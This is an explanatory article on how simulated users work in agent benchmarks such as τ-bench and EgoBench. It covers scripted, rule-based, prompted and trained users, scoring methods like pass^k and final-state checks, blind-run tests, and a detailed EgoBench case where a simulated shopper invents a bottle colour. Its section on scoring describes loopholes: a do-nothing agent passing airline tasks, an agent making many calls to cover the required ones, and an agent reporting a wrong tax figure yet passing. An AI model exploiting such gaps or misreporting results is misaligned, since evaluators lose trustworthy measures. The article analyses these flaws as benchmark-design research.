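# Simulated users in multimodal agent benchmarks: how they describe scenes, give conditional instructions and compare with real people

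## What is a simulated user, and why do benchmarks use one?

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a person so that researchers can test a conversational AI system without finding people to talk to it. The system being tested is an agent, which is software built around a language model that can hold a conversation and take actions on someone's behalf. Researchers usually test agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. In a multimodal benchmark, the agent receives images or video as well as words, and the simulated user has to talk about things in view.

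A shopper wearing glasses with a built-in camera stops in front of a wine shelf and asks, "Is this one dry?" Two bottles are within reach, so the agent in the glasses asks whether she means the green label or the white one. She says the white. The label does not give the sweetness, so the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, in this case the shop's product database. The result shows that the wine is dry. The shopper asks for two bottles in her cart, then changes her mind and says, "Make it one." This exchange is a multi-turn dialogue, in which each side speaks several times and later messages depend on earlier ones. "Make it one" mentions neither the wine nor the cart, so the agent needs the earlier messages to understand it.

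A tester could put the whole errand into one message that names the bottle and the quantity, and many benchmark tasks have this form. One task in VisualToolBench, an image benchmark that Guo, Tyagi and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Seeing* (2025), pairs a photograph of a coffee-shop menu with a request for a hot drink for someone who dislikes steamed milk and sweet tastes. The drink should not be the cheapest coffee on the menu. The expected answer in Scale AI's copy of the dataset is an Americano. The task is a fair test of reading a menu and reasoning about it, but the agent doesn't have to ask questions, remember earlier turns or respond to a user's corrections.

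Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) made this complaint about earlier agent benchmarks in *τ-bench*, and one of their failed runs shows a mistake that a single message would have hidden. A customer wanted to exchange a couple of items. The shop allowed only one exchange request per order, so the agent needed to collect the full list before acting. It exchanged the first item straight away, which made it impossible to exchange the second.

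People could play the customer, and for some purposes they have to, but testing can take thousands of conversations. Yao and colleagues ran each of their 115 retail tasks more than 40 times while debugging them, which comes to at least 4,600 conversations. At an assumed five minutes each, these would take a person about 380 hours. The language models in their main retail set-up cost $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user. Tests with people are also hard to repeat, because a tester who has already played a customer remembers how the conversation went, and a different tester will phrase things differently or give up sooner. A program starts every run from the same instruction with no memory of the last one. *T1-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents, therefore uses a simulated customer with fixed data and working tools, and needs no human during a test.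 A simulated customer's wording can still vary from run to run, but the task and the data behind it stay the same.

### From fixed script to trained user

The simplest design is a fixed script, in which a person writes all the user's turns before the test. VisualToolBench, an image-based example, has 1,204 tasks, 601 of them multi-turn. According to Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page, human contributors with expertise in the subject wrote all the tasks. The dataset stores the images and grading criteria for each turn, with up to five turns per task. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark built on first-person video, classes VisualToolBench as having no dynamic interaction with a user.

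A script gives every agent the same words, so a difference in score cannot come from a difference in the user. It can also test memory by referring back to an earlier turn, and it can include a planned change of mind. But it cannot react to what the agent says. If the agent asks "green label or white?", the next scripted line follows regardless, so an agent that sensibly asks may do worse than one that guesses.

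A rule-based user chooses its next move during the conversation, from a menu that its designers drew up. Kottur, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *SIMMC 2.0*, used one to create 11,244 shopping dialogues set in virtual clothing and furniture shops. Because software generated the shops, it also held a complete record of each view: which objects appear, where they are in the image, and their price, colour and sizes. The dialogues came out of that record in a loop:

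1. A goal generator picks an agenda, for instance browse, then get information, then refine the search.
2. The user program draws an action that suits the current goal, according to set probabilities. The action is a code. A request for something like the two middle jackets on a table becomes "get similar", type "jacket", objects 0 and 8.
3. An assistant program looks up the answer in the scene data and the catalogue, and replies in the same code.
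4. The two continue until they have met every goal or reached a limit on turns.

Human annotators, looking at a picture of the scene, then reworded the exchange as natural speech. A rule-based user of this kind can respond only to replies that its code covers, such as a request to specify which jacket. It talked only to the assistant program, while the data was being produced. Researchers test models on SIMMC 2.0 by giving them the finished recording and having them predict things about it, such as which object the customer means. This is offline replay, in which the recording stays the same whatever the model answers, whereas in closed-loop evaluation the agent's replies change what the user does next.

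Most recent closed-loop benchmarks use a prompted language model as the simulated user. The model reads the conversation so far and a written instruction saying who the user is and what they want, then writes the next message. It can answer a question nobody foresaw, object to a mistake, or accept an alternative the agent offers. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such a user in 258 image-based scenarios. The user can send new pictures partway through the conversation, and in some scenarios it changes its goal or deliberately misdescribes a picture. This freedom makes the simulated user harder to control. It may invent a detail, reveal everything in its first message, or start acting as the assistant. *MM-ToolSandBox* uses a second language model to judge whether the user behaved coherently.

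The last design responds to the objection that these models are poorly suited to simulating users. Developers train them to be helpful assistants that give complete, orderly answers, whereas people type short, vague requests and add the details later. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, therefore trained a model to play users. They took about 384,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o summarise in general terms what each person wanted. They used most of these conversations to train the model to write the person's side, given the summary and the dialogue so far. The training data also marked where each person had stopped, so the model learned to end a conversation.

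The result, UserLM-8b, can respond to free text just as a prompted model can, and its opening messages are about as varied as those of real users. Naous and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct words across openings, and UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for a prompted GPT-4o. However, it works only in text, and its training doesn't cover how people talk about a bottle within arm's reach.

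### How τ-bench runs and scores a conversation

Many later benchmarks follow the pattern of τ-bench, whose name stands for tool, agent and user. It is text only and covers two kinds of customer service, retail and airline. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short.

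A run goes as follows.

1. The program gives this instruction to the user model, which was GPT-4 in the original experiments. The agent never sees it. The agent has the shop's written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the database.
2. The user model opens with a request in its own words.
3. The agent either replies or makes a tool call. The results of tool calls go to the agent alone, so the customer knows only what the agent chooses to tell her.
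4. Each reply joins the conversation history, and the user model writes its next message from there. The agent may take at most 30 actions, counting both replies and tool calls.
5. The user model ends the conversation by writing a special stop marker.
6. A scoring program carries out a final-state check. It compares the database with the one that a correct run would leave, and it searches the agent's replies for any facts that the customer had to learn.

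For Mei Davis, the only correct change to the database is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to her credit card, and the agent's replies must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The run scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The agent can handle the conversation in any way, because Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one outcome was possible. An agent can still score 1 after breaking the shop's policy, for example by returning the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation.

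Both models choose their words partly at random, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An average success rate hides this. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated trials of a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

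where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose an agent tries a task four times and succeeds three times. There are six ways to pick two trials out of the four, and three of those pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6, or 0.5. The plain success rate, pass^1, is 0.75.

The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent succeeds in three of four trials on each of two tasks, while another succeeds in all four trials on one task and two of four on the other. Both have a pass^1 of 0.75. But the first has a pass^4 of 0 because it fails once on each task, while the second has a pass^4 of 0.5 because it succeeds in every trial on one of the two tasks.

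In the original experiments, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the agent must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

### Three meanings of "grounding"

Papers on simulated users with images use the word "grounding" for three different things, often without saying which.

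In computer vision, grounding usually means visual grounding, which is linking words to the right object in an image or video. The words that identify the object, such as the shopper's "this one", are called a referring expression. The views in SIMMC 2.0 contain about 20 objects per dialogue on average, and its customers identify them by position ("the white one closer to us"), colour, shape, or something said earlier ("the one I mentioned"), which can't be resolved from the image alone. Scoring is simple because every object has a number, so it's enough to check whether the model picked the right one.

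Psychologists of language use "grounding" to mean something that two people do together. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe it as adding to common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that speakers share and know they share. The speakers work until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In one recorded conversation they discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers no only after she has asked "Have a car?" and he has said "Yeah." On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not managed to ask his question until she showed that she had understood it. Evidence of understanding can be a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting next remark, or just continued attention.

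The agent in the glasses can succeed at visual grounding and still fail to establish common ground with the shopper. If it silently picks the correct bottle, the shopper has no way to know that it did. Its question about the label makes the choice common ground. A fixed script can supply the shopper's reply only if its writer anticipated the agent's question.

The remaining sense concerns whether the simulated user's own statements match the scene. If the simulated shopper asks for the bottle with the red cap and no bottle has one, the agent may fail through no fault of its own. Liu and colleagues forbid their simulated user to make up details that the task does not specify. In MM-ToolSandBox, however, the user sometimes misdescribes a picture on purpose, and the agent is supposed to notice. A false statement can be a legitimate part of a test if the designers planned it and the scoring accounts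 for it.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that someone bases on it. With a simulated user, that claim is usually about real people, for example that an agent that completes 60% of tasks with the program would do about as well with customers. A benchmark can give the same score every time and still not support this claim, because the simulated user may behave unlike any real customer.

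Some of the evidence concerns whether the simulated user follows its instructions. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the user's instruction and the other 36 to the agent. In a separate check of failed airline runs, the user model's mistakes caused 2% to 4% of the failures. These results suggest that simulated users are mostly fair to the agent, at least in text, but they don't show whether real customers talk the same way.

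The way a simulated user talks can make a large difference to an assistant's score. When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help with coding and mathematics problems, it succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o was also prompted to play the user, and 57.4% when their own model, UserLM-8b, played the user. They regard the lower figure as more realistic because UserLM-8b's messages are closer to what people write. That is a reasonable inference, but both users were programs, and only studies with human participants can show which figure is closer to the assistant's success rate with real people.

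Developers can use a simulated user that is too easy to serve to find out which of two agents is better, as long as it is about equally easy for both. But a shop can't rely on it to estimate how many of its customers will leave with the right bottle, because the estimate would probably be too high.

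## How is a task built so that the agent must look, ask and act?

Liu and colleagues built EgoBench's tasks so that the agent needs both a video, which shows which object the user means, and a database, which holds the facts about it. When a shopper asks about "this one", the agent must recognise the bottle before it can look anything up. In τ-bench, a customer can name the item she wants to return, so the agent can look it up straight away. The current version of EgoBench, from October 2026, has 1,590 tasks in five everyday scenarios.

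### From the video to the database

The tasks start from 68 first-person videos. Liu and colleagues shot some themselves and took others from Ego4D, a public collection of first-person footage. The camera shakes, hands cover labels, and an important object may be in view for only a moment.

The task texts avoid naming these objects. They pick them out by place, by appearance or by the order in which things happened.

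| Scenario | Videos | Tools | Tasks | How a task refers to something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 10 | 20 | 454 | "the bottle with the gold cap" |
| Kitchen | 4 | 28 | 175 | "the staple powder you are sprinkling" |
| Restaurant | 11 | 27 | 316 | "the last dish you pointed at" |
| Warehouse | 25 | 17 | 375 | "the four black cylinders beside the yellow-and-black power tool" |
| Household | 18 | 16 | 270 | "the reflective utensil on the stovetop" |

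Each scenario has its own database. The retail one lists 468 products, with a category, price, tax rate, discount, taste, country of origin, nutrition and allergens for each, and stores customers' carts and shopping lists. It has no field for what a product looks like, so an agent can't search it for a gold cap. The agent has to get the product's name from the video and use it to find the record.

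The agent reaches the database only through tools. Of the 20 retail tools, 12 read information, five change it and three calculate totals. Some tools require more information than a real shop's software probably would. To put a bottle in the cart, the agent must supply the customer's ID, the product name and the quantity, as well as the category, price, tax rate and discount. Liu and colleagues designed the tools this way so that the agent has to collect several facts before it can act.

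The customer's ID is the clearest example of something the agent may have to ask for, since neither the video nor the product records contain it. Whether the agent has to ask depends on how much the simulated user volunteers. In the published run of the wine task described below, the shopper gives the ID in the first message, so the agent never has to ask.

### The wine task as a decision tree

In this retail task, the simulated user plays a budget-conscious shopper with a bottle of wine in each hand. The shopper wants the price of each bottle and the cost of buying both. The agent should then look for wines under 150 yuan from the same country as the bottle with the gold cap. What goes into the cart depends on the result:

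- If one wine is the cheapest, the agent adds a bottle of it.
- If several wines tie for the lowest price, it adds one of each.
- If no wine qualifies, it adds the two bottles in the shopper's hands.

Last, the shopper wants to know the tax on everything in the cart. The work divides up like this:

| Step | Sight | Tools | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the two bottles | Recognise both wines | Look up prices and discounts | Add the two amounts |
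| Find the country | See which bottle has the gold cap | Search for products by country | Infer the wine's country from the list it appears on |
| Find candidates | None | Look up prices and categories for that list | Drop beers and anything at 150 yuan or more |
| Fill the cart | None beyond the first step | Add the chosen products | Find the lowest price, check for ties, or use the fallback |
| Work out the tax | None | Read the cart and calculate | Include what was already in the cart |

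The agent uses vision only in the first two steps, but the later steps depend on what it sees. Suppose it recognises both wines but mixes up which one has the gold cap. Its total for the two bottles is still right. But if the wines come from different countries, it searches the wrong country's list. It may find a cheap wine there when the correct country has none, and add that wine instead of the two bottles in hand. It then calculates the tax correctly for the wrong cart. No tool returns an error, because every call is valid.

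The retail tools can list the products from a given country, but none of them gives the country of a given product. To find the wine's country, the agent has to try a country and check whether the wine is on the list.

Liu and colleagues publish a failed run that went wrong at this point. The agent identified the gold-capped bottle as Mouton Cadet, at 72 yuan after a discount, and the other as Riunite Moscato, at 31.50 yuan. It gave the correct total of 103.50 yuan, even though the payment tool had failed to recognise the shortened name "Riunite" and had returned a figure for only one bottle. It then searched for French products and got 26 names, which did not include Mouton Cadet. The agent still told the shopper that the wine was French, added a Chateau Languedoc at 88 yuan, and reported the tax on a cart that already held seven other bottles.

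The agent was right that Mouton Cadet is a Bordeaux, but the database lists it differently. A shopper who wanted another French wine would have been happy with the result, so a failure like this one is weak evidence of how well the agent would have served a person. There is still a reason to score against the database, since a shop assistant should check the records rather than rely on memory.

It also helps to separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning. Liu and colleagues classify each failed run by checking possible causes in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. They check for badly formatted tool calls first, then for misidentified objects, and only later for missing steps in the logic. If the agent confuses two bottles and then reasons badly, the run counts as a failure of perception.

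### Ties and dead ends

The task has to specify what happens if two wines tie for the lowest price, which shoppers don't normally do, because the scoring program compares the agent's cart with a single correct one. Without the tie rule, an agent could reasonably pick any of the cheapest wines, and without the fallback, an agent that found nothing could reasonably stop, suggest a higher limit or offer a wine from a neighbouring country. Yao and colleagues rewrote their τ-bench instructions for the same reason.

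In a shop, a person would ask something more like "Anything cheaper from the same place as this one?", hear a couple of options and choose. If two wines tied for cheapest, a budget-conscious shopper would probably take one rather than a bottle of each. If no cheaper wine turned up, they would be unlikely to buy both bottles in hand automatically. Fixed rules for these cases make the outcome easy to score, but they remove the part of the conversation in which the shopper decides.

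They also leave gaps. Mouton Cadet itself meets both of the shopper's conditions, since its shelf price is 90 yuan and the required country is its own. If the agent reads the instruction literally, the fallback can never apply. Another published task about the same two bottles avoids the problem by asking for "other wines" from that country.

"Cheapest" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the lowest shelf price or the lowest price after discounts. Chateau Languedoc costs 88 yuan with no discount. Bourgogne Pinot Noir, on the same French list, has a shelf price of 125 yuan but costs 87.50 after a 30% discount. The database keeps price and discount in separate fields, which suggests that the task means the shelf price, but an agent trying to save the shopper money would have reason to compare discounted prices. The agent could ask, but the simulated user's instruction contains no answer,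 and the user is not allowed to make one up.

### What counts as success

EgoBench scores a run against a list of required tool calls. Two annotators independently wrote the list and the relevant visual facts for each task, and they agreed 96.92% of the time. Liu and colleagues re-annotated every task on which the two differed to settle the answer, about 49 tasks if the agreement figure counts whole tasks.

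Agreement this high suggests that people who can see the video understand the tasks the same way. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because both annotators worked from the same database and would share any mistake in it.

For each task, let R be the set of required calls and A the set of calls the agent made. Let s(R) and s(A) be the state of the database after each set has run, and let N be the number of tasks. The three scores are:

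ToolSucc = (number of tasks where R ⊆ A) / N

ResultSucc = (number of tasks where s(A) = s(R)) / N

JointSucc = (number of tasks where R ⊆ A and s(A) = s(R)) / N

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so the first condition holds if the agent made every required call, whatever else it did. The second condition is a final-state check, in which the program computes a hash (a short code derived from the data) for each final database and compares the two. JointSucc is the Joint Success Rate, EgoBench's main score, and gives no credit for partial progress.

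A final-state check on its own misses anything that leaves the database unchanged. In the wine task, an agent could put the right bottle in the cart without looking up the first two prices or calculating the tax, and the cart would still match. In one τ-bench airline task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable, but an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same correct state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6.0% of its retail tasks. EgoBench would catch such an agent because it checks for a list of required calls.

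The list of required calls doesn't catch unwanted extra ones. If an agent adds the right wine and then a second, unwanted one, it has made every required call, and only the final state shows the extra bottle. An agent could also make many calls in the hope of covering the required ones, and EgoBench's cap of 200 calls per run leaves plenty of room for this. Of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro was the most precise, and only 8.92% of its calls matched a required one.

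On an earlier, smaller set of EgoBench tasks with a cooperative simulated user, Gemini-3.1-Pro reached the correct final state in 30.05% of tasks and made all the required calls in 22.01%, but did both in only 20.19%. So in about a tenth of tasks, the database ended up correct even though the agent had missed a required call. In some of these runs, the agent may have been lucky or skipped a question the user had asked. In others, it may have found the same fact another way, for example by reading a price from the cart instead of looking it up. The joint score counts all of these runs as failures, which is fair only if every call the annotators listed is necessary for a correct run.

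Neither check covers what the agent tells the user, so an EgoBench agent can calculate the tax with the right tool, tell the shopper a different figure and still pass. In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent's replies to Mei Davis had to contain two exact amounts.

### Do the tasks require sight?

The design of the tasks is a strong argument that the agent must look. The task texts leave out the names of objects, the retail database doesn't describe how products look, and many required calls need a product's name. A blind agent that guessed the right branch of the wine task would still have to name two particular wines out of 468 products.

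The direct test of whether a task requires looking is to run the same agent on it with the video removed and everything else unchanged. Liu and colleagues report no such run. They trace many failures to misread video, but this doesn't show how many successes depended on the video.

Other benchmarks depend on images less than their designers assumed. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models only the text of image questions. They answered 66.7% correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Some questions could be answered from their wording and others from general knowledge.

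Tasks based on first-person video can require the agent to look. *Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) paired 500 instructions with first-person videos and had agents carry them out on live websites. In one task, the agent has to search two shopping sites for a toaster the same colour as the one in the video and say which is cheaper. An agent using Gemini-3-Flash completed 48.2% of tasks with the video and 4.4% with no visual input. With a detailed written description instead of the video, it completed 23.6%, so the description provided some of the information the agent needed, but much less than the video did.

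Repeating a blind run, in which the model gets no images or video, helps to separate luck from a reliable shortcut. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, GPT-6-astra scored 53.6% on 522 tasks when it had the images or video and 6.6% when it did not. It passed 67 tasks blind at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. Most of the blind passes were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers.

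An agent that can't see the scene would probably get different results in different EgoBench scenarios. The retail tools can't list every product, and "the bottle with the gold cap" doesn't identify a brand. The kitchen tools can list every ingredient in the database, and there are only 61, so an agent that reads about a red ingredient with grill marks could guess tomato without seeing the pan. The household tools can also list every item by name, and a "rectangular wooden board above the counter" may be easy to match to one of those names. A blind run reported by scenario would show whether these guesses work.

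Using each video for many tasks may create another shortcut. Retail has about 45 tasks per video and the kitchen about 44. In published EgoBench runs, three different retail tasks involve the same two wines, Mouton Cadet and Riunite Moscato. A model trained on some of these tasks could learn that a shopper holding two bottles is usually holding those two, and not check the video.

An ordinary blind run could miss this if the model had not yet seen the tasks. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which designers train a blind model on the text of part of the benchmark and test it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, this raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU the model learned little from the training, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. So a benchmark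 can have one kind of shortcut without the other. To measure how much a model gains from having seen other tasks about the same footage, EgoBench's designers would have to keep all the tasks from each video together when they split the data. They could then compare the result with a split that spreads each video's tasks across both parts.

An agent without the video can also ask the simulated user what the bottle looks like, and the user can answer from a written description of the scene. A blind run should therefore cover both the normal dialogue and EgoBench's static mode, in which the user states the whole task in one message and answers no questions. If a blind agent did better in dialogue than in static mode, the user's answers might be supplying information that was meant to come from the video, although taking the task one step at a time could also help. If an agent scored 35% with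 the video and 5% without it, at least 30 of those 35 points would depend on the video.

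## How does a simulated user know what is in the picture?

EgoBench's simulated shopper receives no images, so when the agent asks what a bottle looks like, the shopper can answer only from its written description of the scene.

For the wine-shelf video, this scene description is 72 words long. The shopper stands in front of the shelf, picks up a golden bottle, puts it in the left hand, and reaches for two black bottles with the right. Then the shopper notices another bottle nearby that seems more suitable and picks it up with the right hand. The text's label in the prompt, "Action Description", is accurate because the text mostly covers what the shopper's hands do. The only details of the bottles' appearance are the colours golden and black.

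Liu and colleagues publish three shopping tasks based on this video, all with the same 72-word description. The user gets the description and the task, while the agent gets the video but not the description. In static mode, the user gets only the task.

### Captions that follow a robot

A fixed description suits a short video, because everything in it has happened before the conversation starts, but it would not work for a robot moving around a home, whose view changes with every action. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user for this situation in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*. Their agent controls a household robot in a simulator and has to find objects from camera images and carry them from one piece of furniture to another. In 65 of the 241 tasks the instruction is deliberately vague, and the agent is supposed to ask what the user means.

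The user model, Gemini 3 Flash, starts with a list of where the objects are and a list of where they should end up. Both lists identify objects by codes such as "_4004e25c", which tell the model nothing about their appearance. The captions arrive during the task. In one example, it goes like this:

1. The user asks the robot to move an eating utensil from the sink to a desk. The sink holds three objects, and the user's goal list picks out one of them by its code.
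2. The robot drives to the sink.
3. The simulator works out which objects are in the camera's view and sends the user model a caption for each, such as wooden chopsticks with red tips and a silver fork with four tines.
4. The agent asks which utensil to take, and the user can now answer in ordinary words that it wants the chopsticks.

New captions replace the old ones after every action, so the user always works from the robot's current view.

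This user has the location of every object from the start but is instructed to pretend it doesn't. It can suggest that the robot look inside something, but it may name the target only after the robot reports seeing it. Without this rule, the user could direct the robot straight to the object, and the task would no longer test exploration.

The rule is hard to apply exactly because the captions cover everything in view, including objects the agent hasn't recognised. If the user model treats the captions as the agent's report, it may mention the chopsticks before the agent has recognised them, and so tell the agent what to look for.

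The simulator has a record of which object is which, so its captions should be reliable. SIMMC 2.0's rule-based shopper had the same advantage in its virtual shops. EgoBench uses real footage, which has no such record, so someone has to watch the video and write down what matters. A physical robot's camera images also lack this record, and when Mi and colleagues moved their agent to a physical robot, they replaced the simulated user with a person who watched the live images.

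### Pictures in customer support and social scenes

*ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested customer-service agents for an online shop, mostly on questions about furniture and home appliances. Of the 53 tasks, 18 involve pictures. Qwen-Max, a text model, plays the customer without seeing them. Most of the agents call a separate vision model as a tool and read its answer instead of looking at the pictures themselves. The scoring program searches the agent's replies for keywords, which mainly show whether the agent found out what was in the picture.

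In a real support chat, the customer would normally send the photograph. The body of the paper doesn't explain who supplies it in the simulation, or what Qwen-Max is told about it. A text model can't check the agent's description against the picture, so if the vision tool mistakes a cracked lid for a scratched one, the simulated customer can object only if its instructions mention the crack.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a text agent with a vision tool works better than an agent that takes in pictures directly, but the evidence is thin. Doubao's text model solved nine of the 53 tasks in all three trials, and its vision model solved six. Qwen's text model solved three, and its vision model solved two. The models also differ in ways other than how they receive pictures, and most of the tasks don't include pictures.

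*Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of social behaviour, offers a better comparison of text and images. It had models act out 240 scenes based on the sitcom *Friends*. A model plays every character, so there is no separate user. Each model has a picture of the group and portraits of the characters, and an image editor can redraw a portrait when that character's mood changes. In one scene Chandler claims to be fine, but his face and posture show that he isn't, and Monica has to notice.

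Wan and colleagues had the model either describe the faces, gestures and moods in the pictures before deciding what its character would do, or decide directly from the pictures. The description made the most difference to how well characters adjusted to each other's words and body language, raising the average score across seven models from 31.2 to 49.6 out of 100. All seven improved, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, from 34.1 to 71.8. The score for whether characters got the outcome they wanted hardly changed, at 75.2 with the description and 73.6 without it.

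Each model wrote its description from the same pictures it saw in the other condition, so the description could not add information. Writing it probably helped the model use what it saw. The scoring may also have contributed, because the judges read the characters' private thoughts, and a model that has just listed everyone's expressions may mention them there more often. In either case, giving a simulated user a picture doesn't guarantee that it will take the picture into account.

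| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the simulated user receives | Where the user's scene text comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoBench, dialogue modes | Video | Task and a fixed description | Prepared before the test |
| EgoBench, static mode | Video | Task only | None |
| Mi and colleagues | Camera images with numbered objects | Object layouts, and captions after each action | The simulator's own records |
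| ECom-Bench | A vision tool's answers, or the pictures | Task, personality and customer guidelines | Not specified |
| Wan and colleagues | Pictures, or its own description of them | No separate user | The model playing the character |

### Rules for referring to things

EgoBench's user prompt contains three rules about reference. Under the first, the user does not know the name of any product, even if the task text includes it or the agent has just used it. If the agent asks for a name, the user must say it doesn't know.

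Without this rule, an agent could get the name from the user and would not need the video. The rule also stops the agent from checking its guesses with the user, since it could otherwise list likely names until the user agreed to one. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the agent asks whether the user means the Coca-Cola. The user should repeat that it wants the green mineral water in front of it, without saying yes or no.

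A real shopper with a bottle in their hand can usually read the label. They would also confirm a correct guess, so both sides would know they meant the same bottle. EgoBench's agent often has to act without this confirmation, so the rule tests the agent's vision more strictly but makes the conversation less realistic.

Under the second rule, the user must keep every detail that identifies an object, including words about order. Suppose the task concerns the first green mineral water the shopper points to, and the video shows the shopper pointing to two. If the user leaves out "first", its request fits both bottles, and the agent may choose the wrong one and fail because of the omission. If the user includes the word, the agent still has to work out from the video which bottle the shopper pointed to first.

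ECom-Bench provides some evidence that vague wording makes an agent less likely to succeed. On 20 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time with a calm, patient customer who wrote clearly, and 45.0% when the same customer wrote vaguely. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to vague customers leaving out keywords the agent needs for its tool calls. They chose these tasks because the customer's manner strongly affected the results, so the difference would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark. Real customers can also be vague, and people tend to shorten a description once the listener has understood it. EgoBench's user must keep repeating the full description, which is fairer to the agent but more repetitive than the way a person would speak.

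Under the third rule, the user may use only facts from the task or the scene description, and should answer "I don't know" to anything else. This prevents the user from sending the agent after an object that isn't there, but it also produces odd answers. If the agent asks what colour the cap is, the shopper may have to say "I don't know" while holding the bottle. A language model playing the shopper may make up a plausible colour instead.

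EgoBench's hard mode relaxes this rule. The user may misperceive something unclear, such as taking a blurred cat for a dog, and should then resist the agent's correction. But the user model has no blurred image to misread, so it has to invent the mistake. It also chooses whether to make one at all, so two agents working on the same task may face different amounts of misinformation. MM-ToolSandBox handles this more carefully by building false descriptions into particular scenarios.

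### The dispute over the black bottle

In one of EgoBench's published runs, the user breaks the third rule in easy mode, where it isn't allowed to misperceive anything. The shopper in this task wants to know whether both bottles taste bitter. If neither does, the agent should add a bottle of the right-hand wine to the cart and then calculate the nutritional value of everything in the cart.

The simulated user first says it has a golden bottle in its left hand and a black one in its right. The scene description supports the golden colour but gives no colour for the bottle that ends up in the right hand. The only black bottles it mentions are the two that the shopper reached for before noticing another. The model seems to have given their colour to the bottle the shopper finally took.

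The agent replies that the left-hand bottle is Mouton Cadet, the right-hand one is Riunite Moscato with a blue cap, and neither is bitter. The user objects that its right-hand bottle is the black one, not the one with the blue cap. The agent apologises, points out that the shelf has several dark bottles, and asks for the name of the black one. The user isn't allowed to know any names, so it asks the agent to add whatever is in the user's right hand. The agent adds the Riunite Moscato and reports the totals, and the user ends the conversation.

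The published transcript has no answer key, so readers have to infer the bottle's identity. Four other published runs on the same video suggest that the agent was right. In all four, the agent also identifies the right-hand bottle as Riunite Moscato, and the user never states that bottle's colour or objects to the identification. However, the same model may have produced several of these runs and repeated the same mistake.

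Two of those runs provide stronger evidence and make it very probable that the right-hand bottle was Riunite Moscato. Liu and colleagues present both as failures caused by the agent's claim that Mouton Cadet is French. In their error analysis, they check for misidentified objects before hallucinations or faulty logic, so if the bottle had been something else, they should have counted these runs as errors of perception.

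The user could still have been partly right, because a dark bottle can have a blue cap. But neither the task nor the scene description mentions a cap, so the user's objection was unsupported.

The mistake added only one exchange to the conversation. But an agent that believed the user might have added one of the dark bottles from the shelf. EgoBench would have scored the run as a failure, and because the agent would never have looked up Riunite Moscato, the error analysis would have attributed the failure to the agent's perception. The published totals for perception errors could include cases like this, but counting them would require comparing the user's statements with the videos.

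A simulated user can also help the agent too much when it fills a gap in the text. In the run of the budget shopper's task, the user says that the gold-capped bottle is in its left hand. The task mentions a gold cap and the scene description mentions a golden bottle in the left hand, but neither text makes clear that these are the same bottle. The user model inferred this, apparently correctly. The agent was supposed to find the gold cap in the video, among other things, but after this message it only had to identify the bottle in the user's left hand.

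### Why the checker missed it

EgoBench has a second language model check each user message before the agent receives it. In the published algorithm, the model that writes the message receives the task, the scene description, the agent's latest reply and a summary of the conversation. The checker receives the new message and all of these inputs except the scene description.

Under its prompt, the checker must reject visual details that don't come from the task or the current context. The text of the bitter-wine task mentions no colours, so when the user's first message mentions a golden bottle and a black one, the checker cannot tell that the first colour comes from the scene description and the second does not. Depending on how strict it is, it will either reject accurate details along with invented ones or accept both.

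The user's later objection is even harder to catch. The checker's prompt describes correcting the agent as good behaviour, and gives the example of a user who insists on green bottles after the agent offers blue ones. That correction is justified because the task specifies green. The wine shopper's objection has the same form, but its colour came from the user's own first message. The summary may have recorded that colour as an established fact, because it is written from what the user and agent have said. The transcript doesn't include the summaries or the checker's scores, so it's unclear whether this happened.

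The same gap affects the published figures on how well the simulated user behaves. With the checker in place, the user passed the test for following instructions, which includes not inventing details, in 98.71% of runs. A model judged these runs using the checker's prompt, which doesn't include the scene description. The figure is good evidence that the user rarely contradicts its task, but it doesn't measure how often the user misdescribes the scene.

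A small change would be to give the checker the scene description. It could then detect that nothing in it supports "black", but it would need a fuller list of what the video shows to determine the bottle's true colour.

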